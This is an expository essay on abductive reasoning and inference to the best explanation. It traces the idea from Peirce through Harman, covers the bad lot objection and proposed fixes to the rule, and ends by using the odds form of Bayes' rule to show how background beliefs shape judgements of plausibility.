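# Inference to the best explanation and the world model behind judgements of plausibility

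## Deduction, induction and abduction

Abduction is reasoning from evidence to a hypothesis that would explain it. Doctors use it to infer a disease from a patient's symptoms, and detectives use it to infer a culprit from fingerprints. Philosophers usually count abduction as one of three main types of inference, alongside deduction and induction. In its modern form, also called inference to the best explanation, it means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Which explanation reasoners judge best depends a good deal on what they already believe about the world, and they leave most of those beliefs unstated.

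The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives an everyday example. Tim and Harry had a terrible row that ended their friendship. Now someone reports having just seen them jogging together. The natural conclusion is that they have made up.

That conclusion does not follow logically. Tim and Harry might be former business partners who would rather not meet but still have money matters to settle, and have decided to discuss them during their daily exercise. Both reports would then be true and the conclusion false. The hearer also has no statistics to rely on, because nobody records what share of estranged friends who go jogging together have reconciled. The hearer draws the conclusion because a reconciliation would explain the jog better than anything else that comes to mind. Many philosophers think this also *justifies* the conclusion, but that stronger claim is contested.

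### How the three inferences differ

In a deduction, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. If all As are Bs, and this thing is an A, then it has to be a B. Induction and abduction don't guarantee a true conclusion, because both are *ampliative*, meaning that the conclusion goes beyond what the premises logically contain.

The difference between induction and abduction is less obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates induction with Louise, a Flemish college student. Since 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, one infers that Louise does. This inference relies on the frequency alone, whereas the one about Tim and Harry relies on explanation and involves no frequency. But an abduction can use frequencies too, so the presence of a frequency doesn't make an inference inductive. Someone who has seen many elephants, all of them grey, may infer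 that all elephants are grey because that would best explain why every elephant they saw was grey. On this account, an inference is abductive if it appeals, openly or tacitly, to how well something would explain the evidence, and inductive if it appeals only to observed frequencies.

Deduction is *monotonic*, meaning that a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when someone adds more. Ampliative inferences such as abduction are *non-monotonic*, so an added premise can undermine a conclusion. Suppose the hearer learns that Tim and Harry are former business partners with unfinished financial matters. The inference to a renewed friendship no longer looks safe, even though nothing the hearer believed before, including the row and the jog, has turned out false.

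It helps to look at how the new fact does its damage. It is no evidence that the two men still dislike each other. It acts through a rival explanation, the business talk, which the hearer could have dreamt up earlier but had no reason to take seriously. An abductive conclusion therefore depends on the standing of its competitors as well as on its own merits, and information that seems to have nothing to do with the conclusion can overturn it. (Induction is non-monotonic as well. Learning that Louise moved to Flanders from Spain last month would spoil the inference about her languages.)

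### Peirce's beans and the surprising fact

The three-way division comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), who also coined the word "abduction". *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis*, published in August 1878, illustrated the division with a bag of beans. Peirce, who then called the third kind of inference "hypothesis", showed that each kind uses two of three statements (a rule, a case and a result) to reach the remaining one.

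| Inference | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule: every bean in this bag is white. Case: this handful came out of this bag. | Result: this handful is white. |
| Induction | Case: this handful came out of this bag. Result: this handful is white. | Rule: every bean in this bag is white. |
| Hypothesis (abduction) | Rule: every bean in this bag is white. Result: this handful is white. | Case: this handful came out of this bag. |

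In the bottom row's example, Peirce walks into a room containing several bags of different beans, with a handful of white ones lying on the table. After some searching, he finds a bag that holds only white beans and guesses that the handful came from it. He could be wrong, since another bag could contain some white beans, or somebody could have brought the handful in from elsewhere.

Peirce thought hypothesis a much weaker kind of argument than induction because it reaches further. Induction goes from observed facts to more facts of the same sort, as from these beans to the other beans, while hypothesis goes to a fact of a different sort, often one that nobody could observe directly. In two of his other examples, people find remains like those of fish far inland and suppose that the sea once covered the land, and they find countless documents and monuments that refer to Napoleon and suppose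 that he existed.

In another of his examples, Peirce lands at a seaport in a Turkish province and meets a man on horseback, with four horsemen holding a canopy over his head. He infers that the man is the governor, since he can think of nobody else there who would receive so great an honour. The rule is an explicit premise in the bean example, but here Peirce relies on his own rough sense of who gets a canopy in a provincial town. A traveller without that sense would not have inferred from the same procession that the man was the governor.

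Peirce himself came to think that shuffling the parts of a syllogism was a poor way to explain abduction. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903) he told his audience that the idea had first occurred to him that way, but that the formal definition conveyed little of the real nature of the inference except to people already deep in the theory of syllogisms. He also admitted that in a paper on probable inference he had confused abduction with one variety of induction. The replacement appears in another lecture of 1903, in the part titled *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*. Slightly reworded, it runs:

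1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

Peirce said that abduction asserts its conclusion "only problematically or conjecturally", and the schema shows why it must. Dellsén (2024), in *Abductive Reasoning in Science*, applies the schema to an old problem in chemistry. A burning object goes out in a vacuum. If burning consists of a substance combining with oxygen, that is a matter of course, so there is reason to suspect that the oxygen theory is true. But an older theory held that a burning object releases a substance called phlogiston into the surrounding air. A vacuum has no air to take up the phlogiston, so the flame should go out on that theory too. The schema supports both theories equally, although they contradict each other, so it can suggest hypotheses but cannot choose between them.

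The word "surprising" in the first line makes the need for an explanation depend on the observer. In *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903), Peirce described how people meet each new phenomenon already expecting something. If the phenomenon fits, it strengthens the habits of thought behind the expectation, and they learn nothing new. If it surprises them, it upsets those habits, and they then want an idea that will connect the odd fact to their earlier experience. A neighbour who never heard about Tim and Harry's row would see nothing to explain in their jogging together.

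### Forming a hypothesis and accepting one

"Abduction" now has two senses, and switching between them causes a good deal of confusion in the literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* explains that Peirce used the word for forming explanatory hypotheses, the stage of inquiry in which people come up with ideas. They then use deduction to work out what they would observe if each hypothesis were true, and induction to test those predictions and judge the hypothesis. In the modern sense, abduction is itself a way of deciding what to believe.

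In 1958 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that Peirce's schema for abduction cannot describe how anyone gets a new idea, because the idea A is already in the second premise. He considered whether Peirce meant the schema as a filter for picking out which ideas deserve testing, but rejected that reading too, because infinitely many hypotheses may account for any given fact and the filter would let far too many through. The encyclopedia's reply is that "a matter of course" may require more than Frankfurt allowed. A hypothesis can entail a fact without explaining it satisfactorily, and perhaps only a handful of hypotheses provide a satisfactory explanation.

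Mohammadian argues in *Abduction* that Peirce's mature theory included both inventing hypotheses and ranking them for testing. The ranking considered qualities such as simplicity and breadth, which Peirce placed under what he called the economy of research, along with the money, time, thought and energy a test would take. A high rank did not make a hypothesis more likely to be true. Abduction in this sense, Peirce wrote, "commits us to nothing". Someone curious about Tim and Harry might sensibly check the business explanation first, because one telephone call would settle it, while still thinking a reconciliation more likely.

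The modern sense gets its name and usual form from the American philosopher Gilbert Harman's 1965 paper "The Inference to the Best Explanation". Harman's reasoning, which Dellsén quotes in full, starts from the fact that a hypothesis would explain the evidence. Usually several hypotheses would, so one has to be able to reject the others before the inference is warranted. One therefore needs the premise that this hypothesis would explain the evidence better than any other would, and from that one infers that it is true. Textbooks turn this into the rule that, given some evidence and a set of candidate explanations, one should infer the truth of whichever candidate explains the evidence best. Many philosophers find that too strong and would infer only that the best candidate is probably true, or approximately true. The best candidate may also be only "the best of a bad lot", as the philosopher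 Bas van Fraassen put it, if all the explanations in the set are poor.

Inference to the best explanation adds a comparison between rival hypotheses, which Peirce's schema lacked. It lets a reasoner choose between oxygen and phlogiston instead of only noting that either would explain combustion. The comparison also rules out theories made by joining a list of observations to an arbitrary claim, such as that the moon is hollow. Such a theory entails every observation on the list, so it would be well confirmed if entailing true observations were enough, but it explains them far worse than almost any serious rival.

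Harman wrote that one hypothesis may be better than another because it is simpler, is more plausible, explains more, or is less ad hoc, "and so forth". He granted that the exact nature of these considerations was a problem, but said he would not discuss it further. Much of the later work has been an attempt to explain them.

Scholars argue over whether Harman's inference descends from Peirce's. McAuliffe (2015), in *How did Abduction Get Confused with Inference to the Best Explanation?*, holds that philosophers of science have wrongly cited Peirce's idea as a forerunner of the modern one. Aizawa (2025), in *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, finds this uncharitable, since Harman wrote only that the two correspond "approximately" and was not doing Peirce scholarship. Mohammadian takes a middle position that seems about right. Peirce and the later writers both need a way to narrow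 a vast number of imaginable explanations to a few plausible ones. They differ in that only Peirce tried to explain where the few come from, while only the later writers treat the ranking as a reason for belief.

### Is induction a kind of abduction?

Harman's main claim in 1965 was about *enumerative* induction, the step from "all observed As are Bs" to "all As are Bs". He argued that whenever this step is warranted, it is warranted because the generalisation is the best explanation of the observations. Suppose the grey elephants in the earlier example all belonged to one circus that buys only grey ones. The circus's buying policy would explain why every elephant the person saw was grey just as well as a general truth about elephants would, so the generalisation would lose its support even though the number of elephants observed is the same.

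Harman also argued from testimony. A reader who learns something from a journal article relies on a background belief that the sentence contains no misprint. On Harman's view, that belief fits naturally into the inference, because the best explanation of the printed sentence includes the fact that it was printed correctly. The belief has no role if the reader merely extrapolates from the journal's past record (it printed this and it was true, it printed that and it was true).

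Weintraub (2012) defends the claim in *Induction and inference to the best explanation*, using the belief that flames are hot as an example. People have seen many flames from across a room without feeling heat, so the premise that enumerative induction needs, that flame and felt heat always occur together, is false. Weintraub argues that these cases are not counter-examples because there is a good explanation of them on which the flame is still hot, namely that heat fades with distance. No such explanation is available for someone who only sometimes gets a migraine after eating cheese. A pain that nobody feels is not a pain, so the painless occasions refute the generalisation that cheese always brings on a migraine. Both records contain exceptions, but whether an exception counts as a counter-example depends on how it can be explained.

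This is a strong argument that people cannot do induction on real experience without explanatory judgement, but it is less clear that it reduces induction to abduction. The belief that heat fades with distance presumably has inductive support, and a critic could say that the two kinds of reasoning depend on each other and neither is more basic. Some philosophers have tried instead to reduce abduction to induction. Weintraub notes that Richard Fumerton showed in 1980 how to recast some causal inferences as inductions by spelling out their tacit assumptions, but that he did not address one of Harman's harder cases, in which a detective concludes from fingerprints, motive and a missing alibi that the butler did it. It is hard to say which generalisation the detective would be applying. Inferences to theories about unobservable things are even harder to recast as inductions. Nobody can generalise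 from a sample of observed forces to Newton's second law if, as Weintraub holds, nobody observes forces.

### Why the borders stay in dispute

Part of the difficulty is that writers use the word "induction" differently. Some use it for every inference that is not deductive, which makes abduction a kind of induction by definition. Weintraub reserves it for enumerative induction, on the ground that the interesting question of whether abduction is a kind of induction should not be settled by definition.

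Other disagreements about abduction are substantive. An entry in The Commens Encyclopedia, a reference work on Peirce, argues that abduction is not a distinct kind of inference. On this account, thinking up a hypothesis is not an inference, and every step that is an inference is either a deduction or an induction. Aizawa questions whether abduction has to involve rival hypotheses. Peirce's story of the governor mentions none, and scientists often draw a conclusion from an experiment first and deal with alternatives later, when somebody suggests one. A definition that requires the defeat of all rivals therefore describes justified abduction but leaves out much of what people actually do.

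*The Great Divide*, a chapter on the classification of arguments, finds that no proposed account of the distinction between deductive and inductive arguments seems to solve its problems, although textbooks and research papers still use the distinction. The Tim and Harry example shows one source of difficulty. Adding the premise "estranged friends who jog together have always made up" turns the inference into a valid deduction but makes it no safer, because the doubt moves from the step to the new premise, which is false. Adding the premise is still useful, because it states roughly what the hearer was taking for granted and shows that the hearer never believed it in so crude a form.

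### Plausibility, probability and the world model

The hearer's assumptions are part of the hearer's *world model*, the beliefs, expectations and causal knowledge, mostly unstated, that a reasoner brings to a case. It includes the beliefs that people choose their jogging companions, that enemies tend to avoid each other, that quarrels sometimes heal, and that eyewitnesses seldom invent the people they report seeing. The part that a reasoner states and uses in a particular inference is the *background knowledge*, written K in formulas. When someone mentions the old business partnership, that fact becomes part of K.

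Three terms from probability theory help describe what the world model does. The *prior probability* of a hypothesis is its probability before taking the new evidence into account. The prior probability that Tim and Harry have reconciled might be quite low, given how bad their row was. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, which here is the probability that the two would go jogging together if they had made up. The *posterior probability* is the probability of the hypothesis after taking the new evidence into account, and it can be calculated from the other quantities using Bayes' rule.

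A hypothesis can have a high likelihood and still be improbable, although in everyday English "likelihood" means probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a kitchen in the morning, with crumbs, butter, a jar of jam and an empty milk carton on the table. The obvious explanation is that a house-mate had a midnight snack and was too tired to clear up. Another is that a house-mate ate nothing and arranged the scene to look like a midnight snack. If that were true, the table would look exactly as it does, so the second explanation has a very high likelihood. Hardly anybody would believe it, because people rarely do such things.

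The staged snack lacks *plausibility*, which is how credible a hypothesis is given the world model. Some authors equate plausibility with prior probability and others do not. This matters because Harman listed plausibility, along with simplicity and explaining more, among the things that make an explanation better. If plausibility is just prior probability, then picking the best explanation already involves judging which hypothesis was probable to begin with, and one can ask what the *explanatory virtues*, features such as simplicity that are meant to make an explanation good, add to that judgement. *Explanationism* is the view that how well a hypothesis explains the evidence should affect how strongly we believe it.

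Probability theory lets a reasoner derive new probabilities from existing ones, but it does not supply the starting values. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the orbit predicted by Newton's theory. The prediction assumed that there were no more planets, so either the theory or that assumption was wrong. Newton's theory had succeeded so often that its failure seemed a poor explanation, and John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently proposed an eighth planet, Neptune, which observers soon found. Astronomers preferred a new planet to new physics because of what they already believed about the theory's record, and the orbit alone could not have given them that preference.

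## How candidate explanations are found, and what if the true one is missing

Someone has to think of explanations before anyone can compare them. Harman's inference starts from a list of candidates, so a reasoner who uses it can only choose an explanation on that list.

### Guessing as a kind of reasoning

Peirce held that forming a hypothesis is a kind of reasoning with its own logic. Frankfurt objected that Peirce's schema cannot produce new ideas and counts too many ideas as worth testing. Peirce's later writings bear on both objections. He proposed that people have an instinct for guessing right, which would supply good ideas, and he gave advice on which guess to test first.

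Peirce was not consistent about how much of this to call abduction. Paavola (2004), in *Abduction through Grammar, Critic, and Methodeutic*, collects the relevant passages. In 1901 Peirce counted inventing, selecting and entertaining a hypothesis as one stage, but in 1911 he described abduction as just a conjecture that arises in the mind. In his fullest description, from 1908, someone notices a puzzling phenomenon and looks for circumstances that might bear on it. After "the bursting out of the startling conjecture", the inquirer checks whether the conjecture fits the anomaly and finally estimates how plausible it is. If all of that is abduction, Frankfurt's objection is less serious, because the schema describes only the step in which the inquirer sees that the conjecture fits.

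Peirce inferred that people have this instinct from the progress science has made. In a 1901 passage, which *Peircean abduction* quotes, he imagined scientists guessing at random about the cause of a surprising laboratory result. They would have to consider the position of the planets, or what the dowager empress had been doing five hours earlier. If such guesses were as likely to be true as sensible ones, science would never have made progress. Animals are born with instincts for finding food, so Peirce saw no reason why people shouldn't have one for finding theories. It need not be infallible, as long as the right guess turns up after a finite number of tries.

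In 1883 Peirce mentioned such an instinct but denied that it had anything to do with abduction. He later called it the root of abduction. According to Paavola, he defended it at different times on biological, metaphysical and religious grounds. He seems to have been more certain that people have the instinct than of why they have it.

In 1970 K. T. Fann, who wrote a short book on Peirce's theory, objected that the argument is circular, because the idea that the human mind has an affinity with nature is itself a hypothesis reached by abduction and so cannot support abduction. Bellucci and Pietarinen (2020), in *Peirce on the Justification of Abduction*, accept the circle but deny that it is vicious. Peirce thought deduction, induction and abduction irreducible to one another. If induction alone could justify abduction, abduction would reduce to induction, so its justification has to be abductive.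 But a hypothesis reached by abduction still has to be tested, and on their reading Peirce tested the affinity hypothesis by induction from the history of science.

That history suggests that scientists don't guess at random, but it is weaker evidence for an *instinct*, because learning would have the same effect. A chemist ignores the dowager empress because chemists know a lot about what can affect the contents of a flask. Much of what Peirce credited to instinct could therefore come from the chemist's world model.

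### Which guess to test first

Even good guessers usually have more than one guess, and testing takes a lot of work. Peirce noted in 1901, in a passage reprinted as *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses* (2013), that several able people may need their whole working lives to disprove a single hypothesis. In physics, there are sometimes infinitely many hypotheses about which nobody knows anything. He called the problem of how to use effort well a very grave one.

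In *Lowell Lecture VIII*, Peirce advised that if one hypothesis takes two or three days to test and another takes a month, the quick one should be tested first, even if it seems much less likely. Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose the quick test takes 3 days and the slow one 30, each test settles its hypothesis for certain, and the inquirer stops once the true hypothesis is found. Suppose also that the slow hypothesis has a probability of 0.6 and the quick one 0.2. Starting with the quick test then takes 3 + 0.8 × 30 = 27 days on average, while starting with the slow one takes 30 + 0.4 × 3 = 31.2 days. With these testing times, the quick hypothesis should go first unless it is less than a tenth as probable as the other.

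Peirce himself called it "a very grave mistake" to attach much importance to how likely a hypothesis seems beforehand, except in extreme cases, because he thought these likelihoods were mostly subjective. The arithmetic partly supports him, since rough probabilities are enough when the costs differ by a factor of ten. He also insisted that a hypothesis make predictions that somebody can check. He allowed inquirers to keep one that makes none only if they labelled it as a convenient way of thinking.

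### Choosing a known cause or inventing a new one

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has developed Peirce's view of abduction as a way of searching. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks patterns of abduction mainly help people find a promising conjecture to test in a reasonable time. He distinguishes *selective* abductions, which choose from available explanations, from *creative* ones, which introduce a new concept or theoretical model.

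In selective abduction, the candidate explanations come from the observer's world model. One of Peirce's early examples, which Bellucci and Pietarinen discuss, is a good example of this. Someone sees a horned, bearded, cloven-hoofed animal chewing the cud, and infers that it is a goat. The observer already believes that goats have these features, and reasons from the features back to the animal. But a Siberian ibex has them too. A zoologist would therefore have at least two candidates to compare, while someone who had never heard of an ibex might have only one and feel quite certain of it.

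It also keeps some explanations from being considered. Cabrera, in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, imagines leaving a full six-pack of beer in the refrigerator in the morning and finding one bottle gone in the evening. His wife is the only other person in the house, so he concludes that she drank it. Beer-drinking aliens would also explain the missing bottle, but he doesn't seriously consider them.

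The physicist J. J. Thomson's work on cathode rays, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, is an example of creative abduction. Thomson found that the rays carried negative charge and that electric and magnetic forces deflected them as they would a negatively charged body. He could "see no escape from the conclusion" that the rays were charges carried by particles of matter. Historians commonly regard this as the discovery of the electron. Thomson could not have picked the electron from a list of known particles, but he built the new candidate from what he knew about how charged bodies behave in electric and magnetic fields. Neptune is an intermediate case, because nobody had that particular planet in mind beforehand, but astronomers knew what a planet was and how one could disturb another's orbit.

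Inventing an empty cause is easy. In a play by Molière, a candidate for a medical degree explains that opium sends people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to send people to sleep. Schurz distinguishes fruitful inventions from empty ones by asking whether the new cause unifies several effects. Thomson's particles accounted for the charge and for both kinds of deflection, while the dormitive virtue accounts only for the sleep it was invented to explain.

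### The best of a bad lot

However people come up with their candidate explanations, the true one may not be among them. Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* adapts an example from van Fraassen. A man hears scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet, and his cheese disappears. He doesn't think of a mouse, and considers only three explanations: somebody is playing an elaborate prank on him, he is hallucinating and losing his memory at the same time, or the cheese has come to life. The prank is the best of the three, so under Harman's rule he should believe that he is being pranked.

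Van Fraassen set out the general argument in 1989, in a passage that Schupbach (2013), in *Is the Bad Lot Objection Just Misguided?*, quotes. To believe something is at least to think it more likely true than not. So nobody should believe the best explanation in a set without already thinking that the truth is more likely than not to be in that set. For any hypothesis H on the list,

P(H) = P(H, given that the truth is on the list) × P(the truth is on the list).

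Suppose a scientist is 60 per cent confident that a list of candidate explanations includes the true one and, if it does, 70 per cent confident that the true one is H. Then the probability of H is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. H can therefore be much more probable than every rival on the list and still be more likely false than true. Comparing the candidates more carefully can raise the 0.7 but not the 0.6.

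Stathis Psillos, a defender of inference to the best explanation, challenged van Fraassen to show that the truth is more likely to lie outside the list of candidate explanations than on it. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997) reply in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* that van Fraassen need only ask for a reason to think the truth is on the list. Without one, they argue, the inference assumes that people have some "privilege" that disposes them to hit on the right hypothesis. Peirce's guessing instinct would be a privilege of roughly this kind, but a weaker one than Harman's rule needs, because Peirce expected the right guess to come after enough tries, and it may not be among today's candidates.

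Van Fraassen also made a more ambitious argument. There are probably many theories, most not yet formulated, that fit all the evidence and explain it at least as well as the best current one. They contradict one another, so most are false. He knows nothing else that bears on whether the best current theory is true, so he must treat it as a random member of this mostly false class, and therefore as very improbable.

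This is less convincing, because people usually do know something else. The alien theory fits the evidence about the beer, but Cabrera has no reason to think it as likely as the theory about his wife. Van Fraassen could answer that the aliens are a worse explanation and so don't belong in the class. But then it is doubtful that the missing beer has *many* explanations as good as the obvious one. The argument is stronger for fundamental physics, where everyday knowledge is little help in judging theories nobody has formulated yet.

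### Theories that nobody had thought of

The historical record strengthens the objection that the true explanation may not be among the candidates. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that would have explained their evidence well. He called this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Without such a record, the objection would be weak, because any inference that goes beyond its evidence can fail.

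Dellsén illustrates this problem with nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin supposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. Francis Galton and then August Weismann proposed different mechanisms. All three theories were false, and arguably none explained heredity as well as the chromosome theory of Theodor Boveri and Walter Sutton, which nobody formulated until the early twentieth century. A biologist who compared the three theories with perfect judgement would still have chosen a false one.

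Stanford argues by induction from such cases that if scientists have often missed serious alternatives before, they are probably missing some now. The strength of this argument depends on how similar the new cases are to the old ones. Theories of heredity were about a hidden mechanism of a kind that nobody had yet observed, so biologists had to rely on creative abduction. Someone who finds crumbs and an empty milk carton in the kitchen and infers that somebody had a midnight snack is choosing among familiar causes, so past failures to understand heredity are little reason to doubt that inference. They are a much better reason for caution about new theories of things that nobody can observe directly.

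### Adding "none of the above"

Adding the hypothesis that all the others are false guarantees that the list contains a truth, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this rarely helps. Suppose the candidates are Einstein's special theory of relativity and a rival theory by Hendrik Lorentz, which made the same predictions but assumed that an invisible medium, the ether, fills space. "Neither theory is true" makes no definite predictions, so it is hard to rank as an explanation. It would come last even if one of the unknown theories it covers were better than both.

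Dellsén makes the point with a burglary. Somebody comes home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables. A break-in would explain all of this, while the hypothesis that there was no break-in explains none of it. If we compared the two as explanations, the break-in would win automatically. But any other hypothesis that explained the mess would also beat its own denial, so this kind of comparison can't show which hypotheses are true.

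The philosopher Peter Lipton, a well-known defender of inference to the best explanation, proposed a way round this. In the burglary case, we could compare "no break-in" with a more specific hypothesis, such as a break-in at three o'clock. If the break-in at three ranks higher, then so must a break-in in general, because a break-in at three is a break-in. Dellsén answers that the added detail doesn't make the comparison any easier, because "no break-in" still explains nothing. Lipton also suggested that we can show a hypothesis ranks *below* its denial by finding a rival that beats it. But then the hypothesis is no longer the best on the list, and the same worry applies to the rival.

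A reasoner can set aside some probability for "none of the above", such as the 40 per cent in the earlier calculation, as a reminder that the true explanation may not be on the list. That figure is based on the reasoner's doubt about the list, not on a comparison of explanations.

### Is the objection confused?

Some philosophers have tried to show that the bad lot argument fails even against Harman's original rule. Lipton claimed that the argument is inconsistent. Van Fraassen appears to grant that scientists are good at ranking the theories they have. But they rank them using background theories, and false background theories would make the ranking unreliable, so Lipton concluded that the background theories must be largely true. Scientists got those theories by thinking up and ranking earlier candidates, so in his view they must be good at thinking up true candidates as well.

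Dellsén replies that "good at ranking" could mean ranking theories either by how well the available evidence supports them or by how close they are to the truth. Van Fraassen grants that scientists are good at ranking in the first sense, and they could be even if their background theories were badly wrong, just as a logician can reason faultlessly from false premises. Early in the twentieth century, Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents drift. Most geologists rejected the idea, partly because accepted geophysics implied that continents couldn't move as fast as the theory required. Their ranking was reasonable given what they believed, but evidence from the ocean floor in the 1950s and 1960s showed that it was wrong.

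Psillos uses background knowledge differently, to narrow the field to plausible candidates before they are compared. Cabrera finds this promising but describes a case in which it went wrong. In 1905 Einstein proposed that light is in some sense made of particles. Most physicists rejected the proposal for about twenty years because they thought that only waves could explain how light bends and interferes. Cabrera replies that any inductive method can fail in this way, and that distrusting all background knowledge would mean giving up induction. That is fair, but van Fraassen's argument doesn't depend on such distrust, because background knowledge can remove bad candidates from a list without adding the missing one.

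Schupbach objects that van Fraassen is blaming a form of inference for what people put into it. Suppose Bill comes home late, knocking things over and slurring his words. He could be drunk, he could have developed a cognitive disorder, or he could be pretending, and drunkenness explains his behaviour best. If the true explanation is none of these, Schupbach argues, the fault is in the list of candidates. Inference to the best explanation is no more to blame for a bad list than deductive logic is for false premises.

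The comparison with deduction breaks down, though, because the hypotheses on the list are not premises. In the example of the missing cheese, the premises are that the cheese disappeared amid scratching and pattering, and that the prank is the best of the three explanations the man has thought of. Both are true, yet the conclusion that it was a prank is very improbable, which can't happen in a valid deduction. Dellsén adds that if we judged inferences on the assumption that some hypothesis on the list is true, we would have to approve of absurd inferences. If a source had proposed ten hypotheses and scientists had refuted nine, we would have to infer that the tenth is true, so a record of nothing but failures would become a reason to trust the source.

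Dellsén has the stronger argument about the general rule, but Schupbach is still right that the danger depends on the list of candidate explanations. A doctor choosing among well-studied diseases is usually in a much better position than Darwin was with heredity, although both may reason in the same way.

### Changing the rule

If the objection holds, one can change the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares three versions.

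| Rule | What to infer | What happens if the list contains no true explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Infer the best | The best candidate is true. | The conclusion is false. |
| Infer the best if it is good enough | The best candidate is true, provided that it is also a satisfactory explanation. | The reasoner avoids error if every candidate is poor, but not if a false one seems satisfactory. |
| Infer a comparison | The best candidate is closer to the truth than the others on the list. | The conclusion can still be true. |

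The Dutch philosopher Theo Kuipers pointed out a mismatch between the premise and the conclusion of "infer the best". The premise is only that a hypothesis is better than the others on the list, but the conclusion is that it is true. Concluding that it is "probably" or "approximately" true doesn't remove the mismatch, because those claims aren't comparisons either.

Kuipers's own solution was to infer only that the best available theory is closer to the truth than its rivals. The man with the missing cheese may then conclude that the prank theory is closer to the truth than the theory about living cheese, which does no harm. This rule needs an account of what makes one false theory closer to the truth than another, and philosophers have proposed several. The rule still depends on ranking the theories well. Geologists who applied it to Wegener's theory would have concluded that fixed continents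 were closer to the truth than drifting ones.

This cautious conclusion, which only compares the available candidates, is often too weak to act on. In Dellsén's example, governments adopt costly climate policies because they think it almost certainly true, or near enough, that human activity explains global warming, and not merely because this theory is better than the others anyone has proposed. A comparison is enough for choosing a working hypothesis, which Dellsén takes to be the main function of the inference, since an investigator has to start somewhere and can do no better than the best candidate available. This partly returns to Peirce, for whom adopting a hypothesis meant only taking it up for testing.

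For stronger conclusions, Alan Musgrave and Lipton proposed inferring the best explanation only if it is also good enough. That would stop the man from believing in the prank, which is a poor explanation by any ordinary standard. A 2018 study by Igor Douven and Patricia Mirabile, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found some evidence that people reason roughly this way, at least in some contexts. But nobody has given a clear standard for what counts as good enough. Setting a minimum quality also doesn't deal with the historical cases because, as Dellsén points out, scientists who accepted theories that turned out to be false must have thought them good enough at the time.

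He therefore suggests considering how the search has gone as well as how good the explanation is. In what he calls *explanatory consolidation*, two kinds of information build up over time. As the evidence for a hypothesis grows and becomes more varied, it becomes less plausible that an unknown rival could explain it all equally well. Each failed search for a better explanation also gives people a little more reason to think there is none. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, similarly requires reasoners to have certain justified beliefs about *all* the easily available explanations before they infer the best one. Davey accepts that this makes the inference possible only fairly late in an inquiry.

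These proposals work well for the missing cheese. A mouse is such an easily available explanation that anyone who had looked seriously for alternatives would have thought of it. The proposals are harder to apply to a case like heredity, because a failed search means little unless the searchers were in a position to succeed. When Darwin published his theory of heredity in 1868, biologists had not yet worked out what chromosomes do when a cell divides. Even if they had searched hard for a better theory and found nothing, that would have been only weak evidence that none existed.

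## Ranking two hypotheses by their odds

A reasoner can work out which of two hypotheses is more probable without a complete list of candidates. The comparison takes a few lines of probability theory, and the reasoner's existing beliefs enter it in two places.

### The odds form of Bayes' rule

Let H₁ and H₂ be two hypotheses that cannot both be true, E the evidence and K the background knowledge, and write P(A | B) for the probability of A given B. There are two ways to work out the probability that H₁ and E are both true. One is to take the probability of H₁ and multiply it by the probability of E if H₁ is true. The other is to take the probability of E and multiply it by the probability of H₁ given E. The results must be equal, so

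P(H₁ | E, K) × P(E | K) = P(H₁ | K) × P(E | H₁, K).

Dividing both sides by P(E | K) gives Bayes' rule. H₂ has an equation of the same form, and dividing the first equation by the second removes P(E | K), because it appears in both:

P(H₁ | E, K) / P(H₂ | E, K) = [P(H₁ | K) / P(H₂ | K)] × [P(E | H₁, K) / P(E | H₂, K)].

In words, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other. The new evidence affects the ranking only through this ratio. K appears in every term. (In betting, "odds" usually compare a hypothesis with its denial. Here they compare two named hypotheses.)

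The American philosopher Wesley Salmon's *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* gives an example in which every number is known. A factory has a new machine that makes 5,000 can openers a day, 1 per cent of them defective, and an old one that makes 1,000 a day, 3 per cent of them defective. A can opener picked at random from the day's output is defective. The prior odds are 5 to 1 in favour of the new machine and the likelihood ratio is 1 to 3 against it, so the posterior odds are 5 to 3 in favour of the new machine. It probably made the defective can opener, despite its lower defect rate, because it makes five times as many can openers.

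### Crumbs and butter

In the factory, K consists of a few production figures. In most everyday cases people have nothing so definite, but the same formula applies. Suppose somebody comes down in the morning and finds crumbs and butter on the kitchen table. Perhaps a housemate had a snack, or a burglar broke in and stopped to eat. The numbers below are illustrative.

| What the reasoner knows | Prior of snack | Prior of burglar | Likelihood on snack | Likelihood on burglar | Odds, snack to burglar |
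|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10,000 to 1 |
| All the housemates are abroad | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 to 10 |
| The housemate avoids dairy | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 100 to 1 |

On an ordinary morning, the scene doesn't favor either explanation, because each would produce it half the time. The odds are 10,000 to 1 for the snack only because snacks are that much more common than hungry burglars.

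Then the reasoner remembers that all the housemates are abroad. The prior probability of a snack falls to one in a million (someone might have flown home early without telling anyone), which makes a burglar ten times as probable as a snack. The crumbs and butter haven't changed, and neither has the probability that a snack or a burglar would leave them.

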